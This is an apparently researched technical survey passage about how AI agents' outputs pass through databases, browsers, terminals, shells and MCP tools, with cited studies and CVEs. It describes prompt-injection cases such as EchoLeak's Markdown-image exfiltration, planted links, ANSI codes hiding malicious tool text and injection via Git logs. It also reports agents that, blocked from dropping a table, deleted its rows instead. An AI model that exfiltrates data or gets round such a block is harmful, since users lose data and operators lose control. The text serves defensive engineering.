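An agent that only answers questions can use a read-only database account. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system for querying PostgreSQL in ordinary language that sets its connection to read-only mode, and describes this as strictly more reliable than instructions in a prompt. A read-only account is safer than read-only mode, because a later statement may switch the mode off, as happened with Anthropic's server. The system also returns at most 50 rows by default, to keep runaway queries from exhausting memory. An agent that counted those rows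 could report 50 orders when there were 500.

Agents that have to change data are harder to restrict. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested accounts set up as database vendors advise, which could change rows but could not alter or drop tables. In the first part of the study, a script, not a model, made typical mistakes. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, the restricted accounts blocked every attempt to drop a table or change the schema, but only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates.

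In the second part, four small open-weight models worked on tasks with hidden hazards. On PostgreSQL, the share of trials that permanently lost protected rows fell from 13.7 to 5.1 percent, mostly because the agents could no longer drop a backup table. The share that lost original rows stayed at 4.9 percent. In one task, the agents had to free disk space, and the database blocked them from dropping or emptying a table. In 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL, the agent then deleted rows from the same table with an ordinary `DELETE`, which its account allowed.

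Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the database account's permissions would apply to the remaining ones in the same way. An agent that needs to delete some rows of a table generally also has permission to delete rows it should keep. Kaya and colleagues found that backups made with the vendors' tools could reverse every loss of protected rows in the scripted part of the study, including losses that the restricted accounts' permissions had allowed.

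Permissions can also apply to individual rows. Google Cloud's *Overview of parameterized secure views in Cloud SQL* describes database views that show each user only that user's rows. One reason Google gives is that a model may write too broad a query even when the request is well meant. Such a view would have prevented the shop's chatbot from reading other people's orders, provided that the application, rather than the model, told the database who was asking.

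## HTML, Markdown and terminal output

An agent's reply to its user also passes through interpreters. Programs parse the reply to find headings, tables and pictures, which the chat window then displays. In that sense, the reply is a small program that runs as soon as it arrives.

### From a reply to a page

Suppose an agent answers a question with this line of Markdown:

```
See **[the guide](https://example.org/find?topic=tea&page=2)**.
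```

A Markdown parser recovers a sentence containing a link in bold. Many chat applications then write that tree out as HTML:

```
<p>See <strong><a href="https://example.org/find?topic=tea&amp;page=2">the guide</a></strong>.</p>
```

The `&` has become `&amp;` because an ampersand in HTML can begin a code for another character. The browser's HTML parser turns `&amp;` back into `&` and builds a tree of page elements. A URL parser then splits the address into parts such as the host name and the query after the question mark. Two more parsers handle styles, written in CSS, and scripts, written in JavaScript.

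Carefully written applications pass HTML through a *sanitizer* before the browser receives it. The sanitizer parses the HTML, removes every element not on a list of permitted ones, and writes out the rest. Other applications build the page elements directly from the Markdown tree, which avoids writing out HTML and parsing it again.

A single page therefore contains several languages, and a character can be harmless in one and structural in another:

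| Where the text goes | Parser | Some metacharacters |
|---|---|---|
| Element text, such as a paragraph | HTML | `<`, `&` |
| Quoted attribute, such as a form field's value | HTML | The surrounding quote mark, `&` |
| Address | URL | `:`, `/`, `?`, `#`, `%` |
| String in a script | JavaScript | The surrounding quote mark, backslash, line break |
| Style rule | CSS | `{`, `}`, `;`, backslash |

The surname O'Brien needs no escaping in the text of an HTML paragraph, but in the attribute `value='O'Brien'` the apostrophe ends the value, and the form field shows only "O". Writing the apostrophe as `&#39;` fixes the attribute. The same replacement would be wrong in a script, because the HTML parser does not decode character references there, and the customer's name would become `O&#39;Brien`.

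The database returned an error for O'Brien, but browsers don't report an error for malformed HTML, because the HTML standard defines how to parse every possible string into a tree. CommonMark, a specification of Markdown, likewise counts any text as a valid document. In Alata and Gimenez's terms, every string fits every slot, so a mistake shows up only as a page that looks wrong, if at all.

### Answers with missing pieces

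Markdown allows HTML tags in ordinary text. Suppose a model explains bold type without putting the tags in backticks:

```
To make text bold, put it between <b> and </b>.
```

If the application passes the tags through, the reader sees "put it between and ." with the word "and" in bold, and the two tags the user asked about are missing. An answer about the Java type `List<String>` may show only `List`. This error is harder to notice because `List` is also a valid type. An unprotected `<title>` can hide the rest of the answer, since the browser treats everything up to a closing tag as a title and doesn't display it.

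Backticks prevent all three accidents. The Markdown parser converts `<b>` inside backticks to `&lt;b&gt;`, which the browser displays as the text `<b>`. The habit of using backticks, which caused trouble in commit messages, is correct here. Developers can also switch off HTML in their Markdown parser so that every tag appears as text, but this also disables tags that models use on purpose, such as `<br>` for a line break inside a table cell.

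Tables have a metacharacter of their own, the vertical bar, which is also the shell's operator for sending one program's output to another:

```
| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `sort names.txt | head` | Shows the first ten names |
```

In GitHub's version of Markdown, a pipe character (`|`) in a table separates cells even inside backticks, unless a backslash precedes it. The last row therefore has three cells in a two-column table. The parser drops the third cell, which contains the explanation, and the part of the command after the pipe appears in the explanation column.

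### The fence that closes early

A Markdown *fence* is a line of at least three backticks or tildes that opens or closes a block of code. An opening fence can have a label, such as `python`. A closing fence has no label, uses the same character as the opening fence and is at least as long. When a model puts a whole Markdown document inside one code block, a fence from one of the document's code examples can therefore close the outer block early.

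*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes such a case, which began with a real request in a public chat log. The user asked for a four-slide presentation on bit masks as a Markdown file. Claude Opus 4.5 fenced the whole file with three backticks and used three backticks again for the C examples inside it.

| Line of the reply | What the model meant | What a CommonMark parser does |
|---|---|---|
| 1: three backticks and `markdown` | Open the file | Opens a code block |
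| 19: three backticks and `c` | Open an example | Treats the line as content |
| 23: three backticks | Close the example | Closes the block from line 1 |
| 95: three backticks | Close the file | Opens a new block |

The result still looks like a presentation. But a program that saves the first code block gets only lines 2 to 22, about half the deck. The saved text ends partway through the second slide's example.

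If a Markdown file contains three-backtick fences, wrapping it in four backticks prevents those fences from closing the outer block early. The outer fence has to be longer than any run of the same character inside it, and the content then needs no escaping. Ordinary code can scan a finished document and pick a safe length, but a model writes the opening fence first, so it has to predict what the block will contain.

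On Lee and Kang's main set of prompts, 38.0 percent of the outputs from nine models had acceptable content but a broken boundary. This set was a stress test. A third of the prompts told the model to wrap its whole answer in a fence, and 95.5 percent of the answers to those prompts failed. For a more realistic estimate, they gave 16 models 248 requests from public chat logs, and about 2 percent of the 3,798 usable answers had a boundary failure. The rate was 17.5 percent when a model had wrapped its whole answer in a fence unprompted and 0.77 percent when it had not. All the requests were for Markdown documents likely to contain code, so the rate for chat in general is probably lower.

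Progress on nesting code fences has been narrow. When told to wrap text containing a code fence in another fence, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 34.7 percent of the time, while other newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, failed 96 to 99.7 percent. Sonnet 5 seems to have learned a habit of using four backticks more than the rule that the outer fence must be longer than the inner one. It chose a long enough outer fence in 86.1 percent of cases when told that the inner fence would have three backticks, but in only 6.2 percent when the inner fence had four.

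Telling the original nine models to use at least four backticks for the outer fence cut their average failure rate from 96 to 65 percent. Stating the general rule lowered it by 23 percentage points, and showing one correct example lowered it by 8.

JSON serves as a useful control in the same study by Lee and Kang. All 16 models produced valid JSON at every nesting depth tested. JSON objects open and close with different braces, so the start of an inner object can't be mistaken for the end of an outer one. Python's triple quotes, which are the same at both ends, caused many failures. This supports the idea that the failures come more from identical delimiters than from nesting, although models have probably also had far more training on JSON.

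### When a reply runs a script

A page that displays `<b>` in a reply as bold text may also run a script in the reply, because the browser treats both as markup. In *cross-site scripting*, or XSS, text from an outsider runs as a script in a visitor's browser, as part of a site the visitor trusts. The script can read the page and act with the visitor's login.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration in which a prompt led DeepSeek's model to write HTML containing a script, which the chat page then ran in the user's session. The flaw was in the page, which would have displayed the script as text if it had escaped the model's output. If an application saves such a reply as a ticket or report, the script can run later in the browser of whoever opens it.

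Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match unsafe handling of model output to existing categories of software weakness, including failure to escape output. The source of the text still matters in practice, because developers know that a comment form can contain anything but may think of the assistant's reply as part of their own application.

### Pictures that send data

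Images can leak information without any script. To display an image, the browser sends a request to the server at the address given in the page. The address can contain almost any text, so the request can carry data to that server.

This can happen by accident. Suppose an agent illustrates a sales summary with a chart from a web service that draws charts from numbers in the URL. The service receives the company's sales figures as soon as the summary appears on the screen.

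An attacker can produce the same effect through prompt injection, by getting a model to put private data in an image's address. Willison calls this Markdown exfiltration, and has tagged 45 posts on his weblog as covering exfiltration attacks more broadly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted Markdown links in material for a research agent, and the agent's report included the links in a separate section. Much of the public evidence on unsafe rendering in products consists of single cases like this one.

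The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Microsoft's advisory of June 2025, reproduced in the public vulnerability record GCVE (2025), describes an "AI command injection" that could disclose information to an unauthorised attacker over a network. An attack needed no action from the user, according to Microsoft, which rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

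EchoLeak is a form of prompt injection, like the prompt-to-SQL attacks, although Microsoft filed it under the general category for injection, in which a program fails to neutralise special characters before passing text to another program. Willison (2025) describes the flaw as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which an attacker's instructions lead a model to put private data in a Markdown URL. Escaping every `<` and `&` would not prevent this, because the URL and the data in it would remain intact.

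A more direct remedy is to restrict what the page may load. A website can send the browser a *Content Security Policy*, which lists the permitted sources of images, scripts and other resources, and the browser blocks the rest. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, recommends a policy that blocks all scripts from model output, along with a sanitizer that leaves only links, emphasis and plain images. Plain images can still carry data in their addresses, so the list of permitted image hosts matters as much as the sanitizer. Microsoft (2025) also deterministically blocks known exfiltration methods.

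### Text that controls a terminal

Many coding agents display their replies in a terminal, which is also an interpreter. It shows most characters as they are, but the escape character (ASCII 27) begins an instruction. For example, an escape character followed by `[31m` turns the text after it red, and one followed by `[2J` clears the screen. Programs often print these *ANSI escape codes* for colours and menus, so an agent that displays a raw log file can leave the terminal's text red or erase its own earlier messages.

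The user and the model can also receive different versions of the same output. A progress bar typically prints a carriage return, which moves the cursor back to the start of the line, and then overwrites the old figure. The user sees one line that ends at 100 percent, but a harness that collects the characters without interpreting them may pass every update to the model.

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that escape codes can disguise malicious text in the tool descriptions an agent receives, hiding it from the user. The firm tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code and found that it did not filter the codes from tool descriptions or outputs. That version is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current products. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* notes that many models can also emit the escape character themselves, and that different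 terminals respond to it in different ways.

HTML has `&lt;` for displaying a `<`, but terminals have no general way to mark an escape character as content. A program has to delete the escape character or replace it with visible text such as `^[`. A harness can do this to all text from models and tools, then add its own codes for colour and bold type.

### Keeping the formatting

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, treats all these cases as improper output handling. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* tells developers to treat the model like any other user and to validate what it sends to other components. It also recommends a strict Content Security Policy and encoding output for its destination, such as HTML encoding for web pages.

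The entry fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August. Its scope grew, however, and according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now explicitly covers terminals that act on escape codes and displays that automatically load outside resources. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight came from a community vote and one-quarter from a collection of public incidents, of which OWASP could classify 6,639. The developer Advait Patel, quoted by ReversingLabs, says the entry fell because the other entries were more urgent, not because output handling had improved.

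The advice to encode output is harder to follow for a chat window than for a database. A program can bind a surname to a SQL query as a value, but a model's reply is supposed to contain markup. If the application encoded the whole reply as plain text, the reader would see asterisks instead of bold type. The application therefore has to accept some markup from the model and reject the rest. It can parse the Markdown with HTML disabled, allow only a short list of elements and URLs, and let a template system choose the escaping for each place in the page.

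The developer may not control where a reply is displayed. The same reply can end up in a browser, a terminal, an email or a Slack message, where bold text takes single asterisks rather than double. Even a model that writes perfect Markdown can't reliably match its formatting to the display unless the harness specifies the display in the prompt.

A harness that asks the user to approve a shell command has to display the command first. If the approval window interprets Markdown or escape codes in the command, the user may approve a different string from the one the shell receives. The window therefore has to show every character of the command literally.

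## Escaping and safe unparsing

In all escaping, the sender rewrites a value and the interpreter's parser reverses the change. For example, when an approval window on a web page writes `<` as `&lt;`, the browser turns `&lt;` back into `<`.

### The round-trip rule

Let *t* be the structure a program wants to send, such as the tree of an `INSERT` statement with a surname in one leaf. The program's unparser is correct if, for every *t*,

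parse(unparse(*t*)) = *t*

With the surname Smith, parsing the surname program's output returns the original tree. With O'Brien, the program writes `'O'Brien'`, and the parser returns an error. If the unparser doubles the apostrophe, the parser returns the original tree. Because the rule covers every *t*, successful tests on individual names can't establish it. That requires showing that the unparser handles every character a name might contain. The rule doesn't require that parsing a query and then unparsing it reproduce the original text. This may change the spacing or drop a comment, because the tree doesn't record them.

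*Towards More Security in Data Exchange* (Hermerschmidt, Kugelmann and Rumpe, 2015) extends an older version of the rule that covered only trees a parser could have produced. If a grammar doesn't allow apostrophes inside strings, no parser will ever produce a tree with O'Brien in a string leaf, so the older version doesn't cover that name. Hermerschmidt and colleagues call data malicious if no document in the language parses to it, and they require the round trip to work for such data too. O'Brien's name is malicious by this definition, so the unparser has to handle it whatever anyone intended, which makes the rule useful for accidents.

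### Encoders derived from a grammar

An unparser could simply refuse values that contain metacharacters, but then, as Hermerschmidt and colleagues note, a database query could not mention the publisher O'Reilly. They instead let the designer of a language attach an *encoding table* to each kind of token that can hold data. One of their examples is a small language for lists of tags:

```
Tags → Tag (, Tag)*
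Tag  → < TEXT >
```

The star means any number of further tags may follow. The table for `TEXT` puts a backslash before every comma, angle bracket and backslash. A generator uses the grammar and its tables to produce a parser, an unparser, and matching encoders and decoders.

Suppose a program wants to send the tags `Paris` and `Washington, D.C.`. The unparser goes through the tree, writes the brackets and the separating comma from the grammar rules, and passes each value through the encoder for `TEXT`:

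```
<Paris>,<Washington\, D.C.>
```

The parser reads the comma after the backslash as part of the text, and the decoder removes the backslash. The two commas are written differently because one came from a rule and the other from a value. The backslash also needs an entry in the table, because without one the value `C:\` would become `<C:\>`, and the parser would read the closing bracket as part of the text.

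Languages often contain other languages. This button displays a customer's name when somebody clicks it:

```
<button onclick="alert('[name]')">
```

The name O'Brien is in a JavaScript string inside an HTML attribute, so the unparser has to encode it for JavaScript, the innermost language, first. The JavaScript encoder turns O'Brien into `O\'Brien`, and the HTML encoder turns that into `O\&#39;Brien`. The browser's HTML parser restores the apostrophe, and its JavaScript parser reads `\'` as an apostrophe within the string. If the HTML encoder ran first, it would write `O&#39;Brien`, which leaves the JavaScript encoder nothing to escape. The HTML parser would still restore the apostrophe, and the JavaScript parser would receive `alert('O'Brien')`, which is a syntax error.

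To test their encoders, Hermerschmidt and colleagues built a web page that repeated a visitor's input in several such positions. A scanner sent it 100 attack strings and raised two alarms, both false. They also tried eleven strings by hand, and the browser displayed every one as text. But a person has to write the tables, and a missing entry creates an injection flaw. Benedikt Westermann found one in an early version of their HTML table.

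The method also assumes that the parser and the unparser come from the same grammar, which Hermerschmidt and colleagues call an idealised world. Bash and the major browsers have their own parsers, so an encoder for them has to match a parser that somebody else wrote.

### Why escaping belongs at output

Most programs join strings instead of using a generated unparser. In *LangSec revisited*, Poll treats this as careless unparsing and sees the use of strings in general as a wider problem. A program may store file names, web addresses and pieces of HTML all as strings. The string type doesn't show which parser a value is meant for, or whether another part of the program has already escaped it.

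A programmer who knows that apostrophes cause trouble may want to deal with them as soon as data enters the program. One way is to reject them, but Poll (2024), in *Secure Input Handling*, points to the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch, whose name begins with one. The other way is to escape them on arrival, which requires knowing where the value will end up. A company called O'Brien & Sons needs a different form in each of these places:

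| Where the name goes | Encoded form |
|---|---|
| SQL string | `O''Brien & Sons` |
| HTML paragraph | `O'Brien &amp; Sons` |
| Value in a web address | `O%27Brien%20%26%20Sons` |
| JavaScript string in single quotes | `O\'Brien & Sons` |
| Bash argument | `'O'\''Brien & Sons'` |

An encoded name used in the wrong place will usually either break the structure or show stray characters. Poll therefore recommends that programs store the plain name and escape it only when writing it for a particular interpreter.

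The drawback is that by then it may be impossible to tell which parts of a string came from outside the program. Poll advises escaping everything that isn't clearly meant to contain special characters. Giving plain names and escaped names different types can also help, because the compiler can then reject code that escapes a name twice or not at all.

### PHP's magic quotes

Escaping at input was tried on a large scale in PHP, a programming language for websites. To prevent SQL injection, PHP's "magic quotes" feature put a backslash before quote marks and certain other characters in all the data a script received.

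The backslashes soon appeared outside SQL. The PHP Manual (2005) warned that somebody who emailed the contents of a form might find `\'` throughout the message. Programmers could remove the backslashes with another function, but they had to know which values contained them. The feature was a system-level setting that a script could not switch off while running, so the same script might receive `O'Brien` on one server and `O\'Brien` on another.

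Programs that already escaped their own queries ended up with two layers of escaping. The database removed one layer and stored `O\'Brien`. If an employee opened that record in a form and saved it, the name then had three backslashes, and seven after the next save. Backslash escaping was also wrong for some databases. SQLite treats a backslash as an ordinary character, so the apostrophe in `'O\'Brien'` still ends the string.

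Olson (2008), in *Request for Comments*, proposed phasing out magic quotes, and the PHP project accepted the proposal. By then the developers agreed that magic quotes were not the best solution to any problem. But the feature was on by default in PHP 5.2, and many people relied on it, left it on without thinking, or wrote code that checked for it. Turning it off would remove a protection that some sites depended on, and Olson thought the change would require a very strong effort to educate users.

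According to the PHP Manual's *Magic Quotes*, PHP deprecated magic quotes in version 5.3.0 and removed them in 5.4.0, released in 2012. The manual acknowledges that they helped a few beginners write safer code without knowing it. It now points developers to prepared statements and database-specific escaping functions.

### Templates that detect the context

Many websites build their pages from HTML templates with slots for values. The simplest form of automatic escaping applies HTML encoding in every slot, which is right for a value inside a paragraph but wrong for one inside a script. With *contextual automatic escaping*, the template system works out which language surrounds each slot and applies the encoder for that position. It can do this because the template is available separately from the values.

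Poll describes a version for Google's Closure Templates that uses types to track which encodings a value already has and adds the missing ones. Support for such escaping was once rare. Hermerschmidt and colleagues cite a 2011 study of 14 web frameworks in which only one covered all of HTML, JavaScript, CSS and web addresses.

Contextual escaping has trouble with pages that change after they load. If a script fetches text and inserts it as HTML, the template system would have to follow that text through the JavaScript code to choose an encoder. Poll therefore does not consider the method guaranteed to be secure in complex cases.

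Escaping keeps a value inside its slot but does not control how a program interprets the value there. Even in a simple template, if a web address begins with `javascript:`, the browser runs the rest of it as a script. Such an address needs no character that would end the HTML attribute containing it, so it still works after correct escaping, and the application has to reject it by a separate check. Similarly, a program run from the shell can read a correctly escaped file name as an option if the name starts with a dash.

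### A model has no tree to unparse

All these methods start with a structure and separately stored values, but a model that writes a shell command gives the harness only a string. The model is an approximate unparser, often a very good one, but nobody has shown that it satisfies the round-trip rule for every structure, and the harness has no structure *t* to check the command against.

If a harness parses the model's command and unparses it again, it only reproduces the tree that the string already has. A parser reads `cat Meeting notes.txt` as a command with two file names, and a perfect unparser would write the same two names, even if the model meant a single file called `Meeting notes.txt`.

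Escaping the finished command doesn't work either. PHP's function for this is `escapeshellcmd`. According to the PHP Manual, it puts a backslash before characters such as `>`, `*` and `$`, leaves spaces unchanged, and escapes a quote mark only if it is unpaired.

| Command | After `escapeshellcmd` | Effect on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` | `sort names.txt \> sorted.txt` | `sort` looks for a file called `>` |
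| `cat Meeting notes.txt` | No change | `cat` still looks for two files |
| `cat O'Brien.txt` | `cat O\'Brien.txt` | `cat` prints the right file |
| `cat O'Brien.txt O'Hara.txt` | No change | `cat` looks for one file, `OBrien.txt OHara.txt` |

The function breaks one correct command, repairs one wrong command and misses two others. Even a more sophisticated function could not determine whether the `>` in `sort a > b.txt` is a redirection or part of a file name. In a 2011 discussion on PHP's bug tracker, a developer pointed out that the manual's example misused the function by putting the escaped text between double quotes, which the function isn't designed for.

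Coding agents have had similar bugs, in which a later layer broke a command that the model had written correctly. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.75 of Claude Code fixed a bug that made the Bash tool damage exclamation marks in piped commands, including one that used `!=` ("not equal"). *claude-bash-fix*, a wrapper script for Claude Code, lists other reports in which the harness put a backslash before the dollar sign of an intended `$(...)`.

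### Where a harness can escape

A harness can escape reliably when it receives the value separately. Suppose a tool takes a commit message as its own field. The harness puts the message between single quotes and replaces every apostrophe in it with `'\''`, which closes the quotation, adds an escaped apostrophe and opens a new quotation:

```
git commit -m 'Don'\''t print `date`'
```

Git receives the message exactly as the model wrote it, including the backticks. The intended structure here is a fixed command with one slot, so it is available to the harness.

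Escaping also works when the harness inserts the model's whole command into an outer command as a single value. If the model writes `cat 'Meeting notes.txt'` and the harness runs it on another machine, the harness can send

```
ssh server 'cat '\''Meeting notes.txt'\'''
```

Code that quotes the whole command for the local shell doesn't have to identify which of the model's characters are structural, because the local shell treats them all as content. The local shell removes one layer of quoting, and the remote shell receives the command as the model wrote it. Li and colleagues used this method to remove the loss caused by the added parser in QuoteBench. It also preserved the model's mistakes, so all 33 commands that had failed when run directly failed again.

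### JSON quoting in a shell command

A harness can escape text in the right place but follow the escaping rules of the wrong language. This happened in rtk-rewrite, a plugin for OpenClaw that replaces the agent's shell commands with equivalents for a program called RTK. NVD's *CVE-2026-55249 Detail* (2026) describes the flaw, which became public on 23 June 2026. Version 1.0.0 quoted the agent's command with `JSON.stringify`, a JavaScript function that writes values as JSON, and then inserted the result into another shell command.

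JSON resembles shell quoting closely enough to pass a casual test. In both languages, text can stand between double quotes, and a backslash escapes a double quote or another backslash. The command `sort "my names.txt"` would come through intact. But JSON gives no special meaning to dollar signs and backticks, so `JSON.stringify` leaves them alone. Take this correct command:

```
git commit -m 'Fix `date` column'
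```

The function turns it into

```
"git commit -m 'Fix `date` column'"
```

Inside double quotes, the apostrophes no longer protect the backticks, so the shell runs `date` before it starts RTK. Line breaks are also lost, because JSON writes each one as the two characters `\n` and the shell does not convert them back.

According to NVD, an attacker who can influence the agent's commands can use the flaw to run programs with the plugin's permissions. MITRE's *@rtk-ai/rtk-rewrite* (2026) gives it a severity of 6.3 out of 10, while Rapid7 lists 8.8, assuming that the attacker needs no account and can do more damage. The commit message about a date column can trigger the flaw without an attacker.

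The plugin combined JSON's unparser with the shell's parser, but the round-trip rule holds only when the two match. A test with random text would probably have exposed the mismatch quickly, since any dollar sign followed by a letter is enough to reveal it.

### Keeping text out of the command

An agent can often avoid escaping by sending long text another way. The safest choice depends on what the harness and the receiving program support.

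**Files.** The agent can save a commit message in a file and run `git commit -F message.txt`. As with the text of a GitHub issue, this avoids quoting only if an editing tool creates the file. It also adds a step, and somebody has to delete the file afterwards. A forgotten `message.txt` may end up in the next commit, and two agents working in one directory may overwrite each other's messages. The file has to be on the machine where the program runs, so using `ssh` or a container adds another step. The same method works for whole commands. Li and colleagues report that AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, writes the model's code to a temporary file and runs it.

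A program can also receive text through *standard input*, a channel it reads from while running. For example, `git commit -F -` reads the commit message this way. The harness sends the message and closes the channel to mark its end, so no character in the message can end it early. `ssh` forwards standard input without parsing it, so this method is convenient for remote machines.

However, each program has only one standard input and must be written to read it. The harness must also receive the text separately from the command. If the model has only a shell tool, it has to put the text into a command such as `echo` first, and the quoting problem returns. Standard input offers no protection when the receiving program is a shell, because the shell parses whatever it reads as commands. LangChain's shell tool sends the model's commands this way, as Li and colleagues found in its source code. If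 one of those commands also reads standard input, it can take the commands that come after it as its own input.

**Quoted heredocs.** A model with only a shell tool can put the text in a heredoc with a quoted marker. This handles the commit message that contained both apostrophes and backticks:

```
git commit -F - <<'MESSAGE'
Don't print `date` if it isn't needed
MESSAGE
```

If the message contains a line with only the marker, Bash runs the rest of the message as commands. The model has to choose the marker before it writes the text, as with the outer fence of a Markdown block, but an unusual marker makes a collision very unlikely. A heredoc with any text in it also ends with a line break, so it is unsuitable for a file that must not end with one.

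The quoted marker protects the text only from the shell that reads the heredoc. If a harness puts the whole command in double quotes inside another shell command, the outer shell expands the dollar signs and backticks first. Li and colleagues cite public reports of failed heredocs in Claude Code and in Warp, a terminal with a built-in agent. SynapseAI's *Bash tool* reposts a report that Claude Code's own quoting step altered heredoc markers in piped commands. The suggested workaround was to wrap the command in another heredoc, with a marker made only of letters, digits and underscores.

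OpenClaw's developers fixed a different flaw in February 2026 by removing the shell. On macOS, the program had put login tokens into a shell command that updated the system's password store. OSV's *GHSA-4564-pvr2-qq4h* (2026) explains that the fixed version starts the password program directly and passes the data as one string in its argument vector. The code no longer has to escape the token because no shell parses it.

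## Typed tool interfaces

OpenClaw's repair kept the token out of any text that a shell would parse. A typed tool does the same for everything the model supplies. The model fills in named fields, and ordinary code determines where each value goes.

### Fields and schemas

In MCP, a server publishes each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an *input schema*, which lists the tool's fields, their types and which of them are required. A tool that records changes in Git could have this definition:

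```
{"name": "commit",
 "description": "Record the staged changes",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"message": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["message"]}}
```

The harness puts the definition into the model's prompt. To make a commit, the model writes the tool's name and a JSON object such as `{"message": "Add a lunch menu"}`. A program decodes the object and checks it against the schema. If the message is missing or is a number, the model gets an error and can try again. Otherwise the tool's own code runs.

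A typed interface can let an invalid reply through. Von Hippel and Miyazono describe a common approach in which a program asks a model for an object of a certain shape, tries to decode the reply and converts the result to the expected type. Depending on the programming language, an invalid reply may cause an error or produce an object with the right field names but no values.

Even a strict type check barely restricts a string. A number field can't contain a shell operator, and a field with a fixed list of choices can contain only those choices, but a string field accepts any character. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that converts web pages to Markdown. Its schema required a web address of type string, and its code checked only that the address wasn't empty, so the tool would also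 fetch pages that only the server was supposed to reach. A contributor later restricted it to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that people could still bypass the new check.

Shi and colleagues collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers. All of them had a name, a description and an input schema, but 65 percent of the descriptions covered nothing beyond the tool's basic function, and only 7 percent included any guidance on security.

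### One commit message, two routes

Suppose an agent has renamed a database column and wants to record the change with the message "Rename `date` to `day`".

If its only tool takes a shell command, the model may send

```
{"command": "git commit -m \"Rename `date` to `day`\""}
```

The call passes the schema check because the JSON is valid and the field is a string. But Bash still runs the text in backticks, as with the earlier commit messages, and Git stores something like "Rename Sat Dec 5 10:00:00 UTC 2026 to".

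With the typed tool, the model sends only the message:

```
{"message": "Rename `date` to `day`"}
```

The tool's code, here in Python, starts Git with an argument vector:

```
subprocess.run(["git", "commit", "-m", message])
```

The list has four strings, and Linux and macOS pass them to Git separately. No program searches the fourth string for backticks, quotes or spaces. Git takes the string after `-m` as the message and stores it as the model wrote it. A message that starts with a dash also works, because `-m` needs a value and takes the next string as that value.

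As with a prepared statement, the tool's code provides the protection, so the protection doesn't depend on how capable the model is. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which draws on 39,884 MCP server repositories, lists argument arrays among the main defences in use and describes them as structurally removing the route for injection.

An argument vector helps only if none of its strings is itself a command. `["bash", "-c", "..."]` is a valid list of three strings, but Bash will parse the third as a command. Some systems also build the list from text. Li and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, splits a readable command into an argument vector and starts the program without a shell. This prevents the shell from expanding variables and backticks, but the command is still split at spaces, so a filename like `Meeting notes.txt` needs quotes.

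### Tools that join their fields

Even when the model fills in every field correctly, the tool can still paste the fields into a shell command. NVD's *CVE-2025-53107 Detail* describes this flaw in git-mcp-server, which gives agents access to Git. Before version 2.1.5, the server inserted its fields into command lines and ran them with `child_process.exec`, a JavaScript function that starts a shell. An attacker could run other commands this way, for instance by planting text in a Git log for an agent to read. According to the security firm Wiz, the fix replaced `exec` with `execFile`, which takes the program's name and its arguments separately.

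The model could not have detected the flaw, since a tool's schema doesn't show what the code does with a field. It could not have protected itself by escaping the text either. If a model puts backslashes before the backticks in a commit message and the tool passes the message in an argument vector, the backslashes end up in the project's history. The model should put plain text in a typed field, and the tool has to be built to receive it.

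GitLab's *CVE-2025-54073* (2025) reports the same use of `exec` in a server called mcp-package-docs. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) describes a more awkward case, because the flaw was in a starter kit for MCP servers that other developers were meant to build on. The kit's sample tool, which reports which program is using a network port, pasted the port into one shell command and that command's output into another. The advisory rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and recommends `execFile`.

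That rating may be too high. The code in the advisory declares the port as a number, and a server that enforced this would reject any text containing a shell operator. The advisory doesn't mention this protection, and a developer who copied the sample but changed the port to a string would lose it without changing the line that starts the shell.

A typed field can also pass text to interpreters other than a shell. File paths, for example, have their own syntax, in which slashes separate folders and two dots mean the folder above. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a flaw in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's MCP server for Git. An operator could restrict the server to one repository, but the server didn't properly check the path field against that restriction, so a call could reach other repositories. The paper recommends that the check use the same normalised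 path as the operation that follows, which is the usual fix for a parser differential.

### How common the flaws are

In a search of the public CVE database of security flaws for "MCP", He and colleagues found 119 records up to February 2026. Many concerned unrelated uses of the initials, such as chip packaging. After filtering, 24 remained, of which 7 were command injections and 5 involved file paths. They attributed 18 of the 24 to insufficient input checking. Shi and colleagues also included reports from project pages and found 53 flaws in 45 servers. In 81 percent of the flaws, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation such as a command, a query or a web request.

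These figures cover only reported flaws, and people tend to report serious flaws in well-known servers. The best source for the share of all servers affected is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026). Kraishan downloaded code for 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry and searched it for risky patterns. The search flagged 152 servers, or 1.06 percent, for command or code injection. Kraishan then checked 42 of these findings by hand and judged only 7 to be real, which lowers the estimate to 0.18 percent, or about 25 servers.

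The low figure is probably an underestimate. One person did all the labelling and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, and the scanner read at most 40 files per repository. But even the upper end of the 95 percent interval is only 0.32 percent. Far more servers run operating-system commands, whether safely or not. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found about 1,410 servers whose code refers to such commands, including safe uses.

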